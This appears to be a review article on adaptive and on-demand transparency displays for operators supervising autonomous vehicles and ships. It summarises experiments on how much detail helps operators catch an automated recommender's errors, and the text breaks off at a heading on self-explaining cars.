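# Adaptive and on-demand transparency in autonomous systems

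## What an autonomous system can show its operator, and who decides when

Agent transparency is what an interface reveals about an autonomous system's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and it concerns people who supervise systems that plan and act largely on their own, such as a group of uninhabited vehicles, an automated car or a ship's navigation system. A supervisor who cannot see why the system proposes an action has little basis for deciding whether to stop it. Detail helps the supervisor decide, but reading it takes time and attention, which can be scarce when the decision matters most. Some designers fix the level of detail for the whole task, while others let it vary at the operator's request or by a rule in the software.

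### One mission at three levels of detail

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated task in which a student acts as the operator at a single monitor. A map shows an area to search and two uninhabited vehicles, each with a line tracing its route there. Three numbers describe each vehicle: how long it will take to arrive, how easily outsiders could discover it, and how much fuel it will burn. Lower is better on all three. A side panel shows the weight of each number for the mission, and yellow symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain and show how they affect any vehicle whose route they touch. A decision aid, the Recommender, recommends one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B. The operator has up to 30 seconds to choose one.

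In an invented example, time counts for 80% of the decision and fuel and discoverability for 10% each, and the two vehicles hardly differ in fuel or discoverability. Vehicle 1 would arrive in 20 minutes and vehicle 2 in 24, but rain on vehicle 1's route will delay it by 8 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. The Recommender's calculation leaves out the rain, so its Plan A is vehicle 1.

How much the operator can see depends on the display. In a 2014 US Army Research Laboratory report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues sorted what a display can show into three levels. Researchers call this scheme the SAT model, after the report's title.

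- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. The screen names vehicle 1 as Plan A, draws its route, and shows how heavily the Recommender weighs time, fuel and discoverability.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints that went into it. The screen marks vehicle 1 as better on time and lists the conditions in the calculation. Rain is not among them.
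- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty. The screen gives 20 minutes as vehicle 1's arrival time, the fuel it will have used, and perhaps a margin of error.

The mistake is easiest to see at level 2. An operator who sees only level 1 has to redo the arithmetic from the map, and one who sees only level 3 gets an arrival time of 20 minutes, which looks ordinary. Chen and colleagues did not intend every operator to need all three levels. They suggested that someone short of time might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, but on this mission, showing only those would hide the fact that the system left out rain.

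In the vehicle experiments, the low-transparency screen corresponds roughly to level 1, and the high-transparency screen adds levels 2 and 3 together. The additions are "better" and "poorer" labels and bar graphs, where each bar shows a vehicle's final score and, above it, the conditions that changed the score. Comparing the two screens therefore cannot separate the effect of level 2 from that of level 3.

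Authors also draw the boundaries differently. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) puts goals at level 2 and planned actions at level 3, where Chen and colleagues have both at level 1. Chen and colleagues count uncertainty as part of level 3, while *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment with nearly the same vehicle task, treats the Recommender's confidence in its advice as separate from transparency.

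### Who controls the change

With fixed transparency, the designer sets the level of detail before the task begins, and it does not change. With on-demand transparency, the operator chooses when to ask for more detail. With adaptive transparency, the software adds or removes detail based on a rule or an estimate of the operator's state.

The terms "adaptive" and "adaptable" come from older research on how much of a job a machine should do. *What to Automate* (2013) contrasts automation that designers fix at one level with an autopilot whose level the pilot can adjust at any time, which is "adaptable" automation. O'Hara and Higgins, in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, define "adaptive" automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor performance or high workload. Tatasciore and colleagues use "adaptable transparency" for what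 this report calls on-demand transparency. Adaptive automation shifts work between person and machine, whereas adaptive transparency changes only what the operator sees.

On the rain mission, a fixed display shows either the low screen or the high one, and the operator cannot change it. In the on-demand version that Tatasciore and colleagues used in the second of their two experiments, the mission opens with the low screen and a button that brings up the labels and bar graphs when clicked. They did not test an adaptive version, but one might show the bar graphs automatically whenever a condition lies on the recommended vehicle's route, or hide them when a sensor suggests that the operator has too much to do. Either rule would change the display even if the operator never clicked the button.

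### Four choices in every display that varies

The designer of a display that varies has to decide what triggers a change, what it adds or removes, how fast it happens, and how the display returns to its earlier state.

In an on-demand design, the operator's request triggers the information, but its timing still matters. In their first experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave students a six-second preview of the mission and asked them to choose a level of detail before the Recommender's advice appeared. In the second, students could ask for detail at any point, with the advice already in front of them. Only the second design lets an operator ask because the advice looks odd.

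Adaptive designs have a wider choice of triggers. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) describe adaptive systems as ones that track their users, the current task and the environment, and change their behaviour, often without an explicit instruction. A trigger can be an event in the mission, a drop in the operator's performance, a model's prediction of how busy the operator is, a bodily signal, or a combination of these. Events are the simplest to program, but they don't measure how the operator is coping. A rule that adds detail whenever a new threat appears will add it whether the operator is rested or overwhelmed.

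Designers must decide what information to add or remove, as well as when. Software that detects overload could drop the reasoning and keep the projection, or the reverse, and the rain mission shows how much that choice can matter. Designers can also change the form of the information. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell to draw the vehicles that will arrive soonest as the largest icons and to use opacity to show how well each vehicle suits the task. An operator could then see at a glance why the system had passed over the nearest vehicle.

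Tatasciore and colleagues point out that when an operator clicks for extra detail on a working display, it may take significant time to load. In their experiment, they made the detail appear without delay or clutter because students in a pilot study were already more reluctant to ask for it than the researchers had expected. With an adaptive design, the difficulty is measuring the operator's workload. An estimate that needs a minute of data comes too late for a thirty-second decision, while a display that responds to every small change in the estimate will keep changing as the operator tries to read it.

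The return is the easiest of the four to overlook. In the on-demand experiment, each mission opened with the low screen again, so a student who wanted the graphs every time had to ask every time. A designer could instead keep the last setting. In an adaptive display, a common engineering remedy for flicker is to use two separate thresholds. For example, the display might remove detail when estimated workload passes 70 on some scale and restore it only when the estimate falls below 50. Removing detail can also add to the workload it was supposed to relieve. Chen and colleagues observe that values in a drill-down menu vanish once the operator moves off it, so the operator has to remember them.

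### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they rely on three kinds of indirect evidence.

Questionnaires are the most common in the vehicle experiments. On the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, people rate six aspects of the work from 0 to 100: mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and performance. They also compare the aspects in pairs and say which of each pair contributed more to the workload. Six aspects make fifteen pairs, so the overall score is

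$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of an aspect and $w_i$ the number of pairs in which the person picked it. Mental demand rated at 80 and picked in all five of its pairs contributes about 27 points. Tatasciore and colleagues gave this questionnaire after whole blocks of missions, which is far too late to steer a display during one. In their second experiment they used a quicker instrument, the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique, which gives people five seconds after each mission to rate their workload from 1 to 10.

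Response time can indicate workload without relying on self-report. Researchers usually add a small extra task, such as pressing a key when a light comes on, and treat slow presses as a sign that the main task leaves little spare capacity. Time spent on the main decision is a less reliable measure, because an operator who takes 25 seconds over the rain mission may be struggling or may be comparing the bar graphs with the map, as the designer hoped.

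Physiological signals include heart rate, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain. Sensors can record them continuously without interrupting the operator, which makes them attractive as triggers. But these signals also change for unrelated reasons, such as dim light, which widens the pupils, or climbing stairs, which raises heart rate.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will follow. Chen and colleagues based the SAT levels on these three parts, which they took from a 1995 theory by the engineer Mica Endsley. On the rain mission, the parts are noticing the rain symbol, understanding that the rain slows vehicle 1, and foreseeing that vehicle 2 will get there sooner. Operators answer questions of this kind about their current task in one standard measure, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, and rate their own awareness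 in another, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique. Li and colleagues cite studies of collaborative manufacturing in which gaze correlated strongly with both measures, but they also cite a warning that no single measure captures all three parts.

The SAT levels describe the information a display presents, which is different from the operator's situation awareness. A display can present the system's full reasoning and projections to an operator who takes in none of them.

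### Four outcomes of taking advice

Researchers judge whether an operator made good use of the system by comparing what the operator did with whether the advice was right, because neither workload nor awareness is enough to show this.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

On the rain mission, choosing vehicle 1 is misuse and choosing vehicle 2 is a correct rejection. Chen and colleagues list a fifth possibility, in which the operator rejects wrong advice but chooses another wrong answer. That cannot happen here because there are only two vehicles, but it could with ten.

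Accuracy of automation use is how often people accept correct recommendations or reject wrong ones, but a single overall percentage can hide whether they can tell the two apart. The Recommender in the 2025 experiments was right on 80% of missions, so a block of fifty contained forty correct recommendations and ten wrong ones. An operator who accepts everything without looking gets forty missions right but catches no errors. An operator who accepts 32 of the correct recommendations and rejects 8 of the wrong ones also gets forty right. This second operator can tell good advice from bad, but still rejects eight correct recommendations, which counts as disuse.

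For this reason experimenters report the hit rate $H$, the share of right advice that people accept, separately from the correct rejection rate. They also borrow two quantities from signal detection theory. With $F$ for the share of wrong advice that people accept, and $z$ for the function that converts a proportion into a standard normal score,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

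Sensitivity, $d'$, rises as people get better at telling right advice from wrong. Bias, $c$, is negative when they tend to agree whether or not the advice is right. The operator who checks has a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a bias of zero. The operator who accepts everything has a bias of about −1.9, after the experimenters' small correction for perfect rates.

Correct rejections depend on verification, which means checking the advice against the underlying information before acting on it. This can be hard even with the high screen. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the Recommender's wrong advice came from leaving out a relevant condition, including it with the wrong value, or both. The operator can see an omission as a gap above the bar, but can catch a wrong value only by comparing the number with the map, because the right symbol still appears in the right place.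 Not every error justifies rejecting the advice. On a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, the experimenters planted a mistake too small to change the answer, so an operator who switches to Plan B whenever they find an error will sometimes reject good advice.

### Where the call for varying displays came from

Chen and colleagues warned in 2014 that more transparency would probably increase workload, since the operator has more to read. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reviewed five studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Showing the system's reasoning generally helped operators, but in some of the studies, adding further information made their performance worse. Bhaskara also described Lyons's 2013 proposal that a robot should monitor its operator's workload and detect distress or fatigue, which would trigger an alert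 or shift control to the robot. Adaptive transparency uses the same kind of sensing to adjust what the display shows.

By the mid-2020s, it was common to suggest that transparency should adapt to the operator. In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025) analysed fourteen empirical papers from a broader systematic review, selecting those whose abstracts mentioned transparency by name. They report that emphasis has progressively shifted from static, high transparency towards transparency that adapts to the person. Li and colleagues similarly recommend that designers have the system show more of its reasoning and projections when the operator's awareness drops below what the task needs, and less when it is sufficient. They did not test this proposal on operators.

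A trend in recommendations shows what researchers find promising, not whether the designs work, and Saghafian and colleagues describe the literature's results on transparency as mixed. Because too much detail can hurt, there is reason to look for alternatives to a crowded screen, but a well-chosen fixed display is one of them. To show that a varying display is better than a fixed one, an experimenter has to test both on the same missions and count correct rejections separately from hits. Such comparisons were scarce when the recommendations appeared. Tatasciore and colleagues, publishing in June 2025, knew of only one earlier experiment that had let operators request detail. By their account, it compared requests with requiring operators to go through all the information in a fixed order.

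## What constant detail gains and costs

A display that varies its detail has to beat one that always shows everything, which is hard to do on the vehicle task. Students make better use of the Recommender when every mission comes with the bar graphs, and they usually decide a little sooner. The main weakness of constant detail is that it hardly helps them catch the Recommender's mistakes.

### Six experiments on the vehicle task

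Tatasciore and colleagues expected the high screen to improve accuracy, but their two 2025 experiments did not show this, so they pooled the results with those of four earlier experiments from their own programme. All six compared a fixed low screen with a fixed high one on the same task or a close variant. For each outcome, they averaged the differences between the two screens, giving more weight to the more precise experiments. Their statistical model also allowed the true effect to vary between experiments, which makes the conclusions more cautious.

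Overall, the high-transparency screen raised the hit rate and sensitivity, made correct decisions faster, lowered perceived workload, and raised ratings of trust and usability. It also made students more inclined to agree with the Recommender. It did not improve the correct rejection rate.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the size of these effects in one 2024 experiment. Its Recommender was right on 75% of missions, and students had 25 seconds to decide. Some students also saw a label showing the Recommender's confidence in its advice, but the figures below are for the 64 who did not. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the screens in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

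| Measure | Low screen | High screen | Effect size, $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 91% | 0.70 |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% | no reliable difference |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.79 | 2.18 | 0.39 |
| Bias, $c$ | −0.23 | −0.40 | 0.63 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 0.42 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 | 0.16 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 | 0.34 |

Over a hundred missions, these rates give about 82 right decisions with the low screen and 86 or 87 with the high one. Nearly all of the gain comes from students accepting good advice more often. They accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations with either screen.

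The benefit may also take practice. In the second of the 2025 experiments, students who used the high screen in their first block of fifty missions did no better than those who used the low screen. In the last block, after a hundred missions, sensitivity was clearly better with the high screen than with the low one ($d$ = 0.60). In the first experiment, low and high missions came in random order within one block, and sensitivity did not differ between them. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the mixing may have kept students from developing a routine for reading the graphs, although that experiment also gave a preview of each mission, which could have weakened the effect too. If mixing was the cause, a display that changes from one mission to the next has the same drawback.

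Evidence from other tasks is less settled. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, along with two reviews, as evidence that more transparency can make automation use more accurate without taking more time or adding workload. Rajabiyazdi ran a meta-analysis of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. These findings can both be true because "transparency" covers many different displays, and a benefit from one design can disappear in an average across ten studies.

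### Why more detail can take less time

The usual argument for hiding detail is that people need time to read it, but detail can also save the operator work. The low screen leaves the operator to do the arithmetic from the map, while the high screen shows the Recommender's adjusted scores as bars, with the shorter bar marking the better vehicle.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared two screens in an experiment with 193 participants, who had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the information was accurate. The medium screen had bars with only the final scores in them, while the high screen also showed which conditions the Recommender had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average with the high screen and 18.0 with the medium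 one, and workload on the 100-point NASA-TLX was 53.0 against 57.6. Someone who sees only a final score has to reconstruct the sum to check it. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to their icons and graphs, and point out that earlier studies with less favourable results had typically presented the detail as text.

Both of those screens were already detailed. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) added a group of students who saw no extra information. Averaged over missions with and without a recommendation, correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no added information, 19.9 with the medium screen and 15.7 with the high one. Workload followed the same pattern, at 51.3, 59.3 and 52.9. Part of the extra time may come from the experiment itself, because only students with a medium or high screen had to report after each mission whether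 the information was accurate. Even so, a designer who tried to relieve a busy operator by trimming the high screen to the medium one would have made the work slower and harder.

Extra detail did slow ship navigators down. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study used sixteen traffic situations of varying complexity and four displays that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. More transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload, and it kept the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning from declining in complex traffic. But when the display included the reasoning, they took longer to grasp what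 the system had decided and planned to do, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying transparency where time is critical. The results concern comprehension, so they don't show whether a navigator with the fuller display would have stopped a bad manoeuvre.

Together, these experiments suggest that showing operators more detail doesn't necessarily increase their workload. Detail can still add work, and how much depends on how quickly operators can take in the display and what they would have to work out without it.

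### Agreement with wrong advice

The table's bias measure, $c$, becomes more negative whenever people accept more of the right advice, even if they accept no more of the wrong advice. A more negative $c$ therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are accepting more wrong advice. In the 2024 experiment, they accepted more of the right advice and the same amount of the wrong advice.

Students told right advice from wrong better with the high screen, which could have helped them on both kinds of mission. Based on the average rates, the same gain in discrimination with no change in bias would have raised correct rejections from 72% to about 77%, but the actual figure was 73%. Students also became readier to agree with the advice, which offset most of the potential improvement in catching errors.

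The way the graphs work suggests a reason. On the rain mission, the Recommender leaves out the rain, so its bar for vehicle 1 is too short. The label reads "better", and the green border that marks the better vehicle goes around the wrong bar. An operator who compares only the bars quickly sees the advice confirmed. To find the mistake, the operator has to go back to the map and notice that the rain symbol there is missing above the bar. The graphs save time because the operator can rely on the Recommender's sums, but that reliance also means that errors in the sums go unnoticed.

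Other experiments on vehicle tasks had similar results. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues found that more transparency led people to verify the advice less often, with no gain in accuracy. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity. The programme's later experiments have mostly found no change in correct rejections, which is the better summary of the evidence, but a fall is possible.

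The system's reliability also matters. In their 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues gave each participant a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. With the medium screen, people using the less reliable system were more likely to reject its good advice or misjudge the information behind it. That difference disappeared with the high screen, which is a point in favour of constant detail. But with the high screen, participants correctly rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable system and only 65% from the more reliable one. Participants using the more reliable system did no worse with the medium screen, rejecting 67%.

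Gegoff and colleagues think people looked at the detail less closely when the system was nearly always right. Participants trusted the reliable system more (3.14 versus 2.30 on a five-point scale), regardless of the amount of detail. The drop from 76% to 65% is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a planned comparison between two groups, and the overall test for an interaction between detail and reliability was not significant. Each participant with the reliable system also saw at most 12 missions containing an error, so the individual rates are rough.

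Researchers have tried adding a cue that tells people when to check. In the 2024 experiment, advice labelled "highly" confident was right 90% of the time, and advice labelled "somewhat" confident was right 60% of the time. Students correctly rejected 74% of the wrong advice with the lower label and 64% with the higher one. But they also accepted less of the good advice when confidence was low, and overall they did no better than students who saw no labels. *Transparent systems, opaque results* likewise describes an experiment in which confidence estimates brought no benefit. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the cue was more direct. Students whose trust in the Recommender was too high or too low got feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. Higher transparency again helped, but the feedback did not improve accuracy or add to the benefit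 of the detail.

A more drastic remedy is to give the operator only the information, with no recommendation to agree with. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment with 142 students. Each student completed sixty missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and sixty without. They chose the correct vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without.

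With a recommendation, students who had the medium or high screen were more accurate than those who had neither ($d$ = 0.50). Without one, the extra information made no detectable difference. The researchers had expected the information to help most without a recommendation, because students would have more reason to study it. However, the test for an interaction was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that information helps more with a recommendation than without one. Students correctly judged whether the information was accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. This fits the idea that advice discourages scrutiny, but a difference of one percentage point is little reason to give up the advice.

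### Short deadlines and limited attention

Time pressure is an obvious reason to simplify a display, and Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), tested whether the high screen could reduce its effects. Participants chose vehicles with the Recommender's advice as usual, but had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. Students in the other 2024 experiment, who had 25 seconds, took 11 or 12 on average to reach a correct decision, so a 12-second limit would cut many ordinary decisions short.

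People used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload when they had 12 seconds rather than 25. The high screen, which included graphs, improved accuracy and ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. Tatasciore and Loft take this persistent harm as a sign that time pressure affects how people process the detail.

Constant detail doesn't protect operators from the effects of haste, but it was still helping when the deadline shortened, so hiding it then would have removed a benefit. Simplifying the screen under time pressure makes sense only if the operator can't use the detail in the time left, and 12 seconds was evidently enough to get some use out of these graphs.

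People also differ in how much they benefit from transparency. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared no, medium and high transparency on the vehicle task among people who differed in attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore the rest. More transparency helped those with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but it did not benefit those with lower attention control.

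An average gain can therefore hide a group of operators whom the extra graphs do not help. The experiment compared different people and did not follow the same person from a quiet moment to a busy one, so it does not show that overload temporarily lowers an operator's attention control, which would justify removing detail whenever workload rises. Its result is more relevant to choices that a designer or employer makes once for each operator, such as a personal default setting or extra training in reading the graphs.

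### Where a varying display could do better

On routine missions with compact graphs, hiding detail has little benefit. The full screen is quicker and slightly less demanding to use than the low-detail one, and it helps people accept good advice. A display that varies its detail could match the full screen but is unlikely to beat it. It might do worse if operators need a stable screen to learn how to read the graphs, or if the reduced version makes them reconstruct the missing steps.

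The prospects are better where a decision can't wait and detail is slow to take in, as it was for the navigators. Showing the system's intended action first and its reasoning later could save time. The comparison should still include a clearer fixed display, since part of the delay may come from how the designer drew the reasoning.

Constant detail leaves the most room for improvement when errors are rare. Operators have good reason to stop checking a system that is right nine times out of ten, and detail that is always on the screen is easy to ignore. Detail that appears only when something is unusual, or when an operator asks for it, might get closer attention. The confidence labels and the trust feedback show that closer attention is hard to turn into better decisions, because people can become more suspicious without getting better at telling which advice is wrong. Students accepted seven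 wrong recommendations in 25 with either fixed screen. A varying display would have to reduce that number without making them reject more of the good recommendations.

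## Detail on request compared with detail always shown

The simplest way to vary a display is to give the operator a button that opens extra detail. Tatasciore and colleagues thought a button might help when the system's advice is wrong, which is when constant detail helps least. Theories of attention hold that people process information more thoroughly when they expect it to be valuable, so an operator who has just chosen to open the bar graphs may study them more carefully than one who has had them in view for fifty missions. In experiments published between 2018 and 2025, people who could ask for detail sometimes decided faster and sometimes trusted the system more, but none of the results shows them catching more of its errors.

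### What a request costs

With on-demand transparency, a summary stays on the screen and the operator decides whether to ask for more detail, which they might not read once it appears.

The summary is quick to read, but it also has to give the operator a reason to ask for detail. On the rain mission, the low screen's summary looks normal and the only hint of trouble is the rain symbol on the map, so an operator who hasn't studied the map has no particular reason to click. A designer can add a prompt. Wark, Nowina-Krowicki and colleagues describe one in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, the proceedings of a 2018 workshop organised by Madumal, Singh and colleagues. Their system, AIM, lets one person supervise more than a dozen uninhabited vehicles. When new intelligence means a vehicle's task should be reviewed, the software notifies the operator that an explanation is available. A virtual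 human then talks through the chain of events beside a timeline and a map. The notification gives the operator a reason to ask, but it also interrupts them.

Deciding whether to ask for detail takes effort on every mission, even when operators decide not to ask. To decide well, they have to judge how hard the mission is and how likely they are to get it right unaided, before they see the detail. Tatasciore and colleagues expected this judgement to raise workload.

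Users have to click to open the detail and perhaps wait for it, and the new graphs may crowd what is already on the screen. In a car with a voice agent, the driver has to say a phrase and then listen to the answer while the car keeps moving.

Reading the detail is the only step that can improve the decision, and it is also the hardest to observe. A log of clicks shows that the graphs were on the screen, but the operator may have looked only for the green border around the better bar. Tatasciore and colleagues recommend using eye tracking, or displays that hide each item until people uncover it, to find out how operators learn to use the detail.

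A rough calculation shows when requests save time. Let $t_d$ be the time it takes to decide whether to ask, $t_o$ the time to open the detail, $t_r$ the time that reading it adds to the decision, and $q$ the share of missions on which the operator asks. If reading takes equally long on every mission, an on-demand display is faster than one that always shows everything when

$$t_d + q\,t_o < (1-q)\,t_r$$

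The left side is the time the operator spends deciding whether to open the detail and opening it, and the right side is the reading time avoided. On the vehicle task, $t_r$ may well be negative, since students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* decided sooner with the bar graphs than without them. If so, a button saves no reading time there. A button can save time only where the detail is slow to take in or the alternative is slow to operate.

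### Choosing detail or stepping through all of it

Researchers have usually varied how much a display shows without letting the operator choose. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 systematic review of safety-critical work, screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 studies, all of which compared designs that showed less information with designs that showed more.

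Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, instead varied how people accessed the explanation. In a simulation with several vehicles, explanations were either "demand-driven", where people asked for the information they wanted, or "sequential", where they had to step through the whole explanation in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people who could choose asked for detail on 68% of trials. These participants decided faster and reported higher trust than those who had to step through everything, and were about as accurate.

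The 2018 workshop proceedings contain an early version of this work with more of its numbers. The participants were 36 students, who used uninhabited vehicles to keep watch over assets on and off shore while following standard procedures and responding to alerts. For each decision, an intelligent agent recommended two plans, and the student picked the better one or indicated that neither was suitable. The starting point was the bare recommendation. Tabs at the top right of the screen held three further levels, close to the SAT levels:

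- the input as the agent perceived it;
- what the agent inferred from that input, such as the effect of the weather on whether an aircraft was available;
- the agent's predictions, with their uncertainty.

| Measure | Detail on request | Fixed sequence | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.0% | 50.6% | 0.31 |
| Response time | 55.5 | 65.0 | 0.04 |
| Trust | 4.04 | 3.66 | 0.01 |
| Usability | 2.23 | 2.13 | 0.25 |

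Students who could choose were about 15% faster. The original table labels response time as a percentage, presumably by mistake, but the unit doesn't affect this comparison. The differences in speed and trust are significant at $p < 0.05$, but those in accuracy and usability are not. The 2018 text nevertheless describes the on-demand version as "much easier to use". The 2020 abstract more cautiously reports that performance and usability held steady and at times improved.

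Accuracy was low in both conditions. Someone choosing at random among the three answers would be right about a third of the time. The early results support on-demand detail for speed and trust, but they don't list correct rejections separately, so they don't show whether it helps people catch errors.

The comparison was also with a forced sequence, which differs from a persistent display. In a forced sequence, people must step through the tabs and open every level for every decision, while a persistent display shows everything without clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that deciding whether to ask takes one second, opening the detail takes one second and reading it takes six. A person who asks on 68% of trials then spends an average of 5.8 seconds on the explanation, compared with 7 seconds for the forced sequence and 6 for the persistent display. The on-demand design saves 1.2 seconds over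 the forced sequence but only about a quarter of a second over the persistent display, because most of the larger saving comes from skipping clicks that a persistent display never requires.

A forced sequence has the advantage of making sure that every operator encounters the information that could affect the decision, as Vered and colleagues noted in the workshop paper. A persistent display can't ensure this, since people can ignore what is in front of them. A forced sequence may therefore be easier to beat on speed than on catching errors.

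*How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), a more recent Leiden master's thesis, compares the two fixed formats directly. Participants judged possible misinformation with the help of an AI tool. Some saw a static display of how much each word had contributed to the tool's verdict, and others saw these cues in sequence. Yao found limited evidence that the format made a difference. This result does not fill the gap in the earlier experiment, because judging online text is too different from supervising vehicles.

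### Students who chose their own level of detail

Tatasciore and colleagues made the missing comparison between detail on request and detail always shown. In both of their 2025 experiments, every student did the vehicle task with the fixed low screen, the fixed high screen and an on-demand version. Each student watched a 25-minute presentation on the task, completed 20 practice missions without the Recommender, and then completed 150 missions with it. A session lasted two and a half hours, and students could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

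The first experiment had 73 students. After the preview, they rated the mission's difficulty from 1 to 10. In the on-demand block, they then chose a screen. Once the advice appeared, they had 24 seconds to decide. A label marked each mission as low or high risk, and a wrong decision on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus.

The second experiment used 88 different students, removed the preview, ratings and risk labels, and showed each kind of display in a separate block of fifty missions.

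| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which students chose high detail | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Hit rate, on-demand against fixed low | higher ($d$ = 0.35) | higher ($d$ = 0.25) |
| Hit rate, on-demand against fixed high | no reliable difference | no reliable difference ($p$ = 0.053) |
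| Correct rejection rate | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Time for a correct decision | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Workload, on-demand against fixed | higher | no reliable difference |
| Trust | no reliable difference | higher than fixed low ($d$ = 0.24) |

Across the two experiments, students chose high detail on 41% of missions, but their habits differed widely. In the second experiment, 33 of the 88 students made the same choice on all fifty missions, with 21 keeping the low-detail screen and 12 opening the graphs.

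Students asked for detail when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they gave an average difficulty rating of 5.5 to the missions on which they chose the high screen and 3.9 to the others, a large difference ($d$ = 1.03). Rating difficulty just before choosing may have prompted them to consider it. But the second experiment had no ratings, and 63% of the students who asked for detail at least once still said afterwards that difficulty had guided their choices. They mentioned missions with several relevant conditions or an awkward set of weights.

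Students chose the high screen on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a reliable difference. Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that the money at stake was too small to matter, because an earlier experiment using the same method found that higher risk made people check the advice more and reject more of the wrong advice.

It makes sense to ask for help on a hard mission, but difficulty doesn't indicate whether the advice is wrong. The experimenters classed a set of three weights as hard when two were equal, as in 40%, 40% and 20%, and as easy when one dominated. The rain mission, with time weighted at 80%, counts as easy. An operator who asks for detail only on hard missions might never open the graphs for this one, even though the Recommender hasn't accounted for the rain.

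The results give no sign that detail was more useful when students chose to see it. In the first experiment, students accepted 88% of the right advice with the low screen, 91% with the on-demand display and 92% with the high screen. With the on-demand display, they got most of the gain while opening the graphs on fewer than half of the missions, which is the most favourable finding for the button. In the second experiment, the on-demand display brought only about half the improvement of the fixed high screen. Because students saw graphs on only some of the on-demand missions, one would expect an intermediate result even if they read the graphs they chose to open no more carefully than any others.

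Bias in the first experiment followed the same order, from −0.30 with the low screen to −0.42 on demand and −0.48 with the high screen. Students were more ready to agree with the Recommender when they could open the graphs than with the low screen, and perhaps slightly more ready still when the graphs were always shown. The average correct rejection rate was highest with the low screen, lower on demand and lowest with the high screen. The differences in this rate could easily be due to chance ($p$ = 0.09), so they only weakly support removing the graphs or putting them behind a button.

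The experiments don't show whether the graphs helped on the missions where students opened them. Students opened the graphs on missions they found harder, so simply comparing those missions with the rest would make the graphs look worse than they are. Some students also asked for the graphs far more often than others, and those students may have differed in skill. For these reasons, Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to conclude that students asked too rarely.

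The evidence on workload is mixed. In the first experiment, students reported more workload after the on-demand block than after the fixed one, even though the on-demand block was half as long. In the second, they rated workload after every mission, and their ratings for the on-demand display did not differ reliably from those for either fixed screen. The second measurement is better because it covers the low and high screens separately and doesn't rely on memory of a whole block. Choosing when to look may take some effort, but probably not much when a single click is enough.

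### A car that explains itself when asked

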